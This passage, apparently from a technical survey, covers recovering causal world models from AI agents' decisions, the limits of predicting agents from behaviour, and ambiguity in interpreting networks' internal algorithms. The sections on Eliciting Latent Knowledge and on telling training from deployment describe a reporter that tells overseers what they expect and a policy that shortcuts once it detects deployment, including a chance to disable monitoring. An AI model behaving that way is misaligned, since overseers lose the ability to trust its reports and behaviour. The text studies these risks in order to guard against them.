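$$q(5p-1) - (1-q) = 5pq - 1.$$

The doctor withholds the painkiller when q is small and gives it when q is large, switching at q = 1/(5p). If we see the switch at q = 1/3, then p = 0.6. (If p were below 0.2, the doctor would never give the painkiller in these mixtures, and we would need a second intervention that put everyone in pain.)

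We can repeat this with other interventions in place of the first.

| Intervention mixed with removing all pain | Doctor switches at | Probability of pain |
|---|---|---|
| Infect everyone | q = 1/3 | 0.6 |
| Cure every infection | q = 2/3 | 0.3 |
| Leave the ward alone | q = 4/9 | 0.45 |

Infection doubles the probability of pain, so there must be an arrow from X to Y. Since 0.45 is halfway between 0.3 and 0.6, half the patients are normally infected. This gives us the whole causal model without examining any patients. Richens and Everitt's general proof works in much the same way, starting with the direct causes of the utility and moving back through the graph.

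### The theorems and their assumptions

The first theorem has four main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect any chance variable that influences the utility.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of the chance variables.
- The agent knows which intervention has happened and decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions, even when some of its usual information is missing.
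- The observer knows the utility function and which chance variables exist.

For almost all causal influence diagrams that meet these conditions, the agent's policies determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly. As in the causal hierarchy theorem, the exceptions have measure zero. One exception is a diagram in which a variable changes the spread of the outcomes but never their average, so the best decision is the same regardless of that variable's value.

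The first assumption fits RLVR on single questions, since the model's answer to 17 × 24 does not change the product. It excludes a robot that moves objects around, but *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

Real agents make mistakes, so the second theorem allows a regret of up to δ under every mixture. The observer can then recover approximate probabilities P′ that satisfy

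$$|P'(v \mid \text{pa}) - P(v \mid \text{pa})| \le \gamma(\delta),$$

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph contains no false arrows but may lack some weak ones.

In the painkiller example, when the first intervention infects everyone, a doctor with a regret of up to 0.02 points might switch at any q from 0.327 to 0.34. Our estimate of p would lie between 0.59 and 0.61. With a regret of up to 0.5 points, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1 for infected patients and from 0.2 to 0.6 for the others. Those ranges overlap, so we might miss the arrow from infection to pain.

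Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They allowed regret of up to 30% of the pre-intervention difference in expected utility between the two decisions. The method still found the right causal structure in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were simple rules that calculated the best decision and chose at random when both decisions were within the allowed regret. Because the agents weren't trained networks, the simulation shows that the method tolerates mistakes, but not that trained networks perform well enough for it to work.

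Conversely, a third theorem shows that anyone with an accurate causal model of the environment can calculate good policies for every intervention, and that small errors in the model lead to only small losses. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model because we can calculate either one from the other.

### Whether this counts as knowing the agent's reasoning

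Informational equivalence does not show how the agent stores or uses its information. In the painkiller example, each variable has four local interventions (leave it alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or swap the two values), which makes 16 combinations. One program could store the painkiller's average value under each combination and take a weighted average for any mixture of them. Another could store the graph and the three probabilities, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, and calculate each answer from them. Both programs would always make the same decisions, and the method would recover the same causal model from both, although only the second contains anything resembling a graph.

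The main criticism in *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is that the term "world model" describes a structure inside an agent, whereas the theorem concerns only behaviour. The post compares the result to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in economics. If a person's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, we can construct a utility function that fits them, but the person need not have one in mind. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that the theorem does not show how, or whether, the agent represents the causal model internally.

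There is still a good case that the result tells us something about the agent. An agent that had learned only that two things occur together would make serious mistakes once an intervention separated them. If it avoids these mistakes under every intervention, its decisions must respond to the real causes. We then know what its answers depend on, which is one meaning of "reasoning process". We can also use the recovered model to answer questions we never asked the doctor, such as how much infection increases pain.

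But the result does not reveal the internal algorithm or whether the written reasoning causes the answer. The method would recover the same causal model from both the computing policy and the justifying policy. The Alignment Forum post's suggested name, "implicit behavioral causal world model", is accurate.

An objection in the same post is that the theorem's agent is told about each intervention directly, whereas a real agent has to notice changes through its senses. Richens and Everitt give the good reply that telling the agent what has changed makes its task easier, so the harder task requires at least the same knowledge. Extracting the causal model would still be hard in practice, because someone would have to describe many strange mixtures of interventions to the agent and rely on its decisions being good in all of them.

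The theorem also assumes an agent that already performs well, and does not show that training can produce one. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not determine the causal model, the agent can't learn it and will fail under some intervention. A developer who wants the theorem's guarantee must therefore train on data that determine the causal model, and then check performance well beyond the training distribution.

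### Agents with goals that take many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

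The method again relies on finding the point where a decision switches. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30% of the time. We give the robot a choice of two goals: press a left button and then have at most k of its next 100 pushes succeed, or press a right button and then have more than k succeed. The best choice is the right button for every k up to 29 and the left button from 30 onwards, so we can infer from the switch that the door opens on about 30% of pushes.

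Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another, and P̂ the estimate. If the agent achieves every goal of depth up to n at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For P = 0.3 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for an agent that succeeds half as often. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P = 0.001, it is about 0.0045 for a perfect agent, more than four times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about that event.

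Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next state doesn't need such a model. Its choices might show that one button is more likely to work than another, but they don't usefully narrow down how likely either is to work.

In their experiment, an agent learned to act in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent mastered deeper goals. This is encouraging, although the environment was tiny compared with a language model's.

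Good performance on every goal reveals less than good performance under every intervention. If two variables change in the same step, an agent can plan perfectly from the probabilities of their joint values without knowing whether one causes the other. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. They also say their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan.

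The wide range of goals is essential. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers an agent that maximises a single ordinary reward. Its policy picks one action for each state. If there are 5 actions and 20 states, and all environments are equally likely beforehand, learning the best policy gives us 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, of information about the environment. Describing that environment fully takes 1,900 probabilities, so the policy leaves out most of the detail.

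Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, if δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin to choose between the two buttons, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough, each a choice between two sequences.

One of Cifuentes's extensions implies that an agent that does well on every goal must have accurate information about the hidden states, even in an environment where all states look the same, because the goals refer to those states. The agent could even achieve a goal without any sign that it had done so. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing how the hidden states behave. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs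 with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav therefore recover a model of the observations, for environments that can be reset repeatedly.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) is more critical, showing that when an agent lacks the assumed competence on some set of goals, we can construct a false model of the environment that makes its behaviour look competent. An observer who looked only for a model that explained the agent's choices might find this one, so the observer needs independent evidence of how well the agent performs.

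Another option is to examine the agent's value estimates, its predictions of future reward, as well as its choices. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers a model from these estimates. In one test, the agent was trained only on goals about a robot arm's position. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were close to optimal on goals about velocity, so the value estimates contained information that the original goals did not directly require.

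### Predicting an agent from one environment

Developers usually see a model in a limited range of conditions and want to know what it will do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much of this an observer can predict. They assume that the agent chooses whatever is best according to an internal causal model, and that this causal model correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the training environment.

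In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. The AI will then advise patients after another drug has fixed their blood pressure at that level. Two causal models fit the training data exactly but predict different outcomes for these patients.

| Treatment | Success in training | Success after the change, first model | Success after the change, second model |
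|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose B if its decisions follow the first model and A if they follow the second, but nothing in the training data shows which it will choose.

The data do limit how much better or worse B could be. Among the 40% of patients who already had the right blood pressure, all recover on B and half recover on A, so this group adds 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B's overall advantage. We don't know what either treatment would do for the other 60% at the new blood pressure, so they could add anything from −0.6 to 0.6. B's overall advantage must therefore lie between −0.4 and 0.8.

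More generally, let P(z) be the share of training cases that already had the new value z, and let g be B's advantage from those cases, counted as a share of everyone. If the treatment doesn't affect that share, B's overall advantage after the change lies between

$$g - (1 - P(z)) \quad\text{and}\quad g + (1 - P(z)).$$

If 90% of patients had already had the new blood pressure and g had been 0.45, the range would have been 0.35 to 0.55, and we could have predicted that the AI would choose B. Experiments in several environments can narrow the range further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that we can't rule out any decision if we know only that something about a variable will change, and not how.

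The analysis also covers an agent whose internal goal differs from the one in the data. If the agent's own measure agrees in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers by the official measure, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the relation between the two measures is unknown, we can infer nothing about the agent's choice from the data.

These results are consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which assumes we can see the agent's decisions under every intervention. An observer who could set the patients' blood pressure and ask the AI for its decision would have the answer immediately.

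### Questions that nobody can check

Running an experiment and rewarding the right answer require someone who can create the conditions and someone who knows the answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, is about the second requirement. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might have information about the theft that doesn't appear in the footage.

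The developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault using the AI's internal state. They can reward it only on questions whose answers they know. At least two reporters would do equally well:

- The direct translator reports what the AI's internal state implies about the diamond.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe about the diamond and reports that.

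The two give the same answers to every question that people can answer correctly, but different answers when the thief fools everyone, which is when the developers most need the truth.

Staging a robbery helps only partly. The developers know they removed the diamond, so they can mark "it is still there" as wrong and penalise a reporter that imitates someone who sees only the footage. But a reporter that imitates the person writing the answer key, who knows about the staging, would still get full reward.

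Mistakes in the answer key make the problem worse, because the human simulator then earns more reward than the direct translator. If people are confidently wrong about 1% of the training questions, the direct translator loses 1% of the reward and the human simulator loses none.

Richens and colleagues suggest that extracting an agent's world model could help when the agent knows more about its environment than its supervisors do. This may work where people can name the relevant states and confirm that the agent achieves goals involving them. In the vault, they would have to confirm that the agent protects the diamond even when the camera is wrong. If they can only check goals about the footage, Cifuentes's observation applies, and an agent could achieve those goals perfectly without knowing where the diamond is.

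### Telling training from deployment

In other cases, people could score the answer easily but can't create the relevant conditions during training. Suppose M is 0 during training and 1 in deployment. One policy always works problems out properly, while another does so when M = 0 but takes a shortcut when M = 1. Both earn the same outcome reward in training, however varied the questions are.

If M is never 1 in training, then P(z) = 0 and g = 0. Bellot and colleagues' limits then allow the advantage of one decision over another in deployment to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Only assumptions about the model, or evidence from outside training, can narrow that range.

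The second policy works only if the model can detect M. Since 2025, AI companies and outside evaluators have reported that advanced models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. Researchers have also found that models can distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance. So the necessary cues often exist, but a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it.

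Developers can make the cues less reliable by training on realistic tasks. If the second policy misclassifies 5% of its training questions as real use, and its shortcut always fails on them, it loses 0.05 in average reward, and an ordinary outcome reward then favours the first policy. Developers can also grade a sample of real conversations and train further on the results, so that M is sometimes 1 when the model earns a reward. Neither method covers situations that are too dangerous to stage and too rare to appear in the sample, such as a real opportunity to disable the monitoring system.

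## Why the same answers can come from different internal algorithms

Even if we knew a model's answer to every possible question, we might not know how it reaches those answers. One program could calculate 17 × 24 by long multiplication, while another could add up 24 seventeens. Both would get every product of whole numbers right, so we couldn't tell from their answers which program we had. Similarly, if we recover a causal model of the environment from an AI model's decisions, we still don't know how the AI model reaches those decisions.

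### Machines in sealed boxes

Edward Moore studied this problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each state produces an output, and each input moves the machine to its next state. An experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the outputs but cannot look inside the machine.

Suppose a machine has a light that is on whenever the experimenter has entered an odd number of 1s. The machine might have two states, one for even and one for odd, or it might have four, counting the 1s from 0 to 3 and then starting again at 0, with the light on at 1 and 3. An experimenter who sees only the light could not tell which design the machine uses, whatever inputs they tried.

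In the four-state machine, states 0 and 2 give the same outputs as each other for any sequence of inputs, and so do states 1 and 3. Merging each pair gives the two-state machine. Moore proved that if a machine can get from any state to any other, merging such states always leads to the same smallest machine, apart from the names of the states. So if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states, experiments can identify the smallest machine that behaves like the one in the box. Without that limit, the experimenter can't rule out that the light will behave normally throughout the experiment, even for a thousand inputs, and then stay off.

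Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people store visual images in a form like a picture or as a set of abstract statements. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone could not settle the question.

In his framework, a theory of the mind specifies three processes. Encoding (E) turns what a person sees into an internal representation, transformation (T) changes the representation, and decoding (D) turns the result into a response. Suppose a function f translates every representation in one theory into a representation in a rival theory, and f⁻¹ translates it back. The rival theory can then use the processes

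$$E^* = f \circ E, \qquad T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D \circ f^{-1},$$

where the process on the right of each "∘" happens first. The translations cancel, so both theories predict the response D(T(E(s))) to any stimulus s.

Anderson applied this to an experiment in which people saw rotated letters and decided whether they were normal or mirror images. In a picture theory, the mind might store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and turn the grid in small steps until the letter was upright. In a statement theory, it might store a list of lines and their angles to the letter's axis, and change the recorded orientation in the same small steps. Both theories predict that people take longer when the letter is further from upright.

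The proof covers response times too, but only if the rival processes can run fast enough. Anderson thought nobody knew enough about the brain to rule out such speeds. He accepted that decisive physiological evidence could settle the question, and that simplicity might be a reason to prefer one theory over another.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected, among other things, to Anderson's assumption that an invertible function connects the two theories. If people store the colour of every point in a scene under one theory, but only "a red car" under another, no function can recover the first representation from the second. Anderson had excluded such pairs from his proof, so the objection doesn't refute it, but the exclusion means that the proof covers fewer rival theories.

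The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought other evidence could distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he considered "relative complexity evidence" the most important kind. This includes how long a person takes on one problem compared with another. A program that multiplies by repeated addition would take about four times as long on 17 × 96 as on 17 × 24, while long multiplication would take about the same time on both.

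Anderson's argument suggests that a program could include delays that make its timings match another's. Pylyshyn answered that a theory should also specify the mind's basic operations and how long they take, so a theorist could not add delays freely. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* replies that timing cannot decide between the theories without evidence about the brain. This is a serious problem in psychology but a smaller one for language models, because we know their basic operations. Timing is still less useful for language models because a standard transformer uses the same layers for every token, so a single pass takes about as long for an easy question as for a hard one of the same length. The scores the model gives to possible answers can be more informative.

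### When the function fixes the weights

For some neural networks, the function from inputs to outputs leaves almost nothing open. Consider a network with one hidden layer, whose output is

$$F(x) = c_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \tanh(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

In a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons and a single output, each hidden neuron has incoming weights w, a bias b and an outgoing weight c. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the function the network computes, and neither does reversing the signs of one neuron's w, b and c, because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u). In *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map* (1992), Héctor Sussmann proved that these are the only changes to the weights that preserve the function, provided no network with fewer hidden neurons computes it. With ten hidden neurons, about 3.7 billion settings of the weights give the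 same function, but they differ only in the order and signs of the neurons.

Charles Fefferman extended this to networks with more layers in *Reconstructing a Neural Net from Its Output* (1994). For almost all choices of weights in the tanh networks he studied, the function also determines the number of layers and the number of neurons in each.

Sussmann's theorem doesn't apply to redundant networks. If two hidden neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. Outgoing weights of 3 and 7 would give the same function as 9 and 1, as in the a + b = 10 problem. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can be anything without changing the output. Large networks are usually very redundant, and developers can often remove many of their weights with little effect on performance.

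Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The same is true of multiplying and dividing by any other positive number, so infinitely many weight settings produce the same outputs.

Both theorems also assume that we know the exact numerical output for a continuous range of inputs. A verifier for a language model receives only final answers to separate questions.

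Developers have the weights of their own models but lack a simpler description of what those weights do. More than one such description may be correct.

### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have studied this in detail with modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Small transformers can learn this for a clock with, say, 59 hours, and two networks that get every sum right may use different algorithms.

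The "clock" algorithm places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The network stores each point's cosine and sine rather than its angle, so to add two angles it has to multiply one number's cosine and sine by the other's.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes a second algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers, inside the circle. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies in the direction 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420° again. For 1 + 1, which is also 2, the midpoint lies at 30°. So 30° and 210° both stand for the answer 2, like two opposite slices of a pizza.

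The two algorithms score possible answers differently. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the formulas. If ω is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for answer c to the sum a + b are

$$\text{clock: } \cos(\omega(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(\omega(a+b-c)).$$

Both formulas give the highest score when c is the right answer, but the extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks the gap between the right answer's score and the others when a and b are far apart on the circle. For 9 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of the two numbers is the centre of the circle, so the pizza formula gives every answer a score of zero. On a 59-hour clock, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is only 0.03 for numbers 29 apart.

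Networks can avoid this by using several circles. On a circle where each step covers 15/59 of a turn instead of 1/59, the factor for the same two numbers is 0.39. When the scores from all the circles are added, the right answer can get the highest total for every sum.

We could therefore distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm without examining the network's internals, by checking whether its scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are. This is like Pylyshyn's timing evidence. If the network always gives the highest-scoring answer, these differences don't affect an outcome reward. If it samples answers according to their scores, lower scores for the correct answer lead to more mistakes, and the reward may distinguish the algorithms slightly.

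Which algorithm a network learns depends partly on its architecture. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute, whereas the clock algorithm needs multiplication. *The Clock and the Pizza* predicted that networks with no tendency towards multiplication would be more likely to learn the pizza algorithm. *Modular addition without black-boxes* reports that small transformers with constant attention, where the attention weights don't depend on the input, do use the pizza algorithm.

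*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4.

Since 59 is prime, it has no factors to use in this way. But on the circle where adding 1 moves a number 15/59 of a turn, adding 4 moves it 60/59, just over one full turn. A neuron that responds strongly to some number on this circle therefore responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it, which gives an approximate remainder on division by 4. Groups of neurons that use other circles give other approximate remainders, and only the right answer fits them all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm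 for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* found this pattern in both a clock network and a pizza network.

The argument convincingly describes what the two networks have in common, but it doesn't make the earlier distinction wrong. We need the lower-level description to predict that a pizza network will be less confident when a and b are nearly opposite, although the higher-level one is enough to predict that, on the circle in the example, the highest-scoring wrong answers will be four away from the right one.

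An algorithm can also be described at lower levels. The original work on the pizza algorithm tried all possible inputs to check that a layer of the network doubled the angle. To explain how this works, *Modular addition without black-boxes* describes the layer's neurons as carrying out numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces. So we have to choose a level of description before we can say whether two networks use the same algorithm.

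### Many explanations of one network

Even after we choose a level, looking inside a network might not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search almost completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

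They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. It is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only activations above 0.7. Both labels roughly describe a neuron that adds up its inputs.

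Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. XOR is the same as "at least one input is 1, but not both", so one algorithm has a variable for "at least one". To test whether some neurons play this role, we can use an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, and save the activations of those neurons.
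2. Run it on 0 and 0, but overwrite the same neurons with the saved activations.
3. Check whether the output is 1, as it would be in the algorithm if "at least one" changed from false to true.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output. For two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to match variables to neurons with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

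As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the analysis started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this because a network trained on more tasks may have fewer neurons available for each one. A developer could therefore reduce the ambiguity by training on more varied tasks while still rewarding only the answers, although training on several gates didn't eliminate it in these experiments.

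These numbers are hard to apply to larger models. XOR has only four input combinations, so each explanation is tested on few cases, and many of the explanations may differ as little as the two labels in the example. But the search left out larger circuits and variables spread over several neurons, so the true counts are higher. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, which suggests that the problem is not limited to logic gates.

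### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

In large networks, a variable such as a running total may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a function that translates a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. They usually restrict this map to linear functions, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction, some alignment map will match almost any algorithm to almost any network that solves the same task. Besides solving the task, the network has to meet four conditions:

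- We can put its possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ends.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Suppose a network has memorised the answers to multiplication questions, and we want to show that it works out 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 20 = 340 to 17 × 4 = 68. The activations identify the question, so a complicated enough map can calculate 340 from them and label it "first product". We then replace 340 with 360, the first product from 18 × 24. The algorithm would now answer 360 + 68 = 428. Some set of activations makes the network answer 428, so the map can translate 360 and 68 into those activations. The network passes the test although it never calculated either product.

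Sutter and colleagues also tested this on the Pythia language models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first records the order in which the names appear. With a complicated map, it perfectly matched even models with random weights, and it matched the small models well although they never learned the task. With a linear map, the match was close to perfect only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

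The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that the map will work on new inputs. But they tested the learned maps on new examples, so the problem is not purely theoretical.

A linear map avoids the problem in these experiments because it is less able to do the computation itself. But linearity is an extra assumption, and a linear map may miss information that some networks encode in non-linear ways. In another of Sutter and colleagues' tasks, a variable seemed to become much harder to find in a network's third layer, but a non-linear map found it there almost perfectly.

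### Many circuits in language models

Several 2026 studies looked for the same ambiguity in language models. They found many different circuits, but the differences often had little effect on the computation.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple copying task. Given the prompt "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with D. They varied how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits, each a set of connections between parts of the network, from five Pythia models.

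The models seem to have copied rare and common tokens in a similar way, although the circuits found for them had different connections and those for rare tokens were larger. Circuits found with one kind of token usually worked on the others, and a core of connections shared by most kinds recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Internal states were also interchangeable between common and rare tokens. Repeating the search with equally common tokens also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search method selecting among redundant connections.

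Finding no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task where a cue determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Their method detected the difference in six models that used different components for the two rules. In the copying task, it could still have missed accuracy differences smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, or differences within a single component.

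The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured the overlap between circuits on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. The circuits that two search methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

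The conclusion also depended on the level of description. Circuits made of large components mostly used the same components for every example of a task, but removing one task's circuit impaired performance on other tasks about as much as on that one. Circuits were much more specific to a task when they were made of single neurons, but typically only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit were among those that recurred across examples.

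Redundancy also appears within small groups of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires identifying Simba to reach the answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model prefer Simba. The same method worked for 28 of 32 model-question combinations.

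Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results. So when intervening on a group of neurons changes an answer, that group can affect the answer, but intervening on other neurons might have changed it too.

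These studies concern several explanations of one trained model, but separate training runs can also produce models that differ internally. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of a language model that differed only in their random numbers. In one model, which had 99% accuracy, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a task. In another, which had 97% accuracy, it took five. The two models could still use the same algorithm, since five heads could share the work that one head does in the other model. But neither the training recipe nor similar accuracy determined where the computation happened.

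He and colleagues also calculated how much evidence an experiment needs to establish a claim about a network's internal mechanism. Let D be the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false, under the best choice of trials. If the chance of wrongly asserting the claim must be at most α, an experiment that is sure to establish it when it is true needs on average at least

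$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

trials. For α = 0.05 and D = 0.1, that is about 30. If D is 0, no number of trials is enough.

In one of their examples, D = 0 for behavioural tests because two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, give the same outputs with the same probabilities at the moment of response. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. Recording internal units can therefore distinguish networks that behavioural tests cannot. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He et al. established 220 of the 223 claims they tested about circuits. But those claims were about which components are enough to carry an answer, which is much narrower than identifying the algorithm the model uses.

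Sun and Toneva (2026) compared algorithms more directly in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They hand-coded six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first, and two counted the numbers. They made 100 different networks for each algorithm. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so an outcome reward would hardly distinguish them.

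The method can be used without knowing the networks' algorithms. It makes altered versions of each network that keep its algorithm, then checks whether the network's internal representations are closer to those of its own altered versions than to the other network's. If they are not, the two networks probably share an algorithm. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, comparisons between different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and comparisons between sorting and counting algorithms scored 0.01.

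This is good evidence that internal data can distinguish algorithms that give the same answers. But the method assumes that linear transformations are the right way to compare representations, and that we can alter a network without changing its algorithm. Sun and Toneva could guarantee the second assumption for the hand-coded networks, but for ordinary language models they had to rely on circuits that they or other researchers had found.

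### Training on internal states

If different algorithms leave different traces inside a network, a developer could use those traces in training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed one way to do this, called interchange intervention training, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022). It uses the swaps described above to train the network, not just to test it.

Suppose a developer wants a network to calculate 17 × 24 as 340 + 68, and chooses a group of neurons to hold the first product. In training, the developer copies the activations of those neurons from a run on 18 × 24 into a run on 17 × 24. The network then has to answer 428 instead of 408. The total loss is

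$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda L_{\text{swapped}},$$

where the first term measures errors on ordinary questions, the second measures errors after swaps, and λ sets their relative importance.

If the loss reaches its minimum on every question and swap, the chosen neurons have the same effect on the answer as the first product in the algorithm. A network that ignored those neurons and recalled 408 would not reach that minimum. The developer chooses the neurons in advance, so the training also avoids the problem with unrestricted alignment maps, which can do the calculation themselves.

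The method assumes that the developer knows a suitable algorithm and can calculate the right answer after each swap. This is easy for multiplication but difficult for writing a proof or planning a project. The method also constrains only the variables that the developer includes. It doesn't constrain how the network calculates 17 × 20, so two networks could do this differently and both have zero loss.

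A developer could apply the same idea to written reasoning by changing the total in the text from 408 to 398 and training the model to answer 398. This would favour the computing policy over the justifying policy, but it might teach the model to repeat mistakes in its own working. The developer would therefore need to decide when the model should follow the text and when it should correct it.

Han and colleagues, who introduced the term process aliasing, proposed a method that doesn't require a known algorithm. They train a small scoring network, with about 46 million parameters, on a language model's final-layer activations and on its attention weights averaged over the last few layers.

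The scoring network is trained on several sampled responses to each question, with their answers checked. It learns to score the internal states behind right answers above those behind wrong ones, and real attention weights above scrambled versions. During reinforcement learning, a response that scores above the average for its question gets a larger advantage, on top of the usual advantage from its answer.

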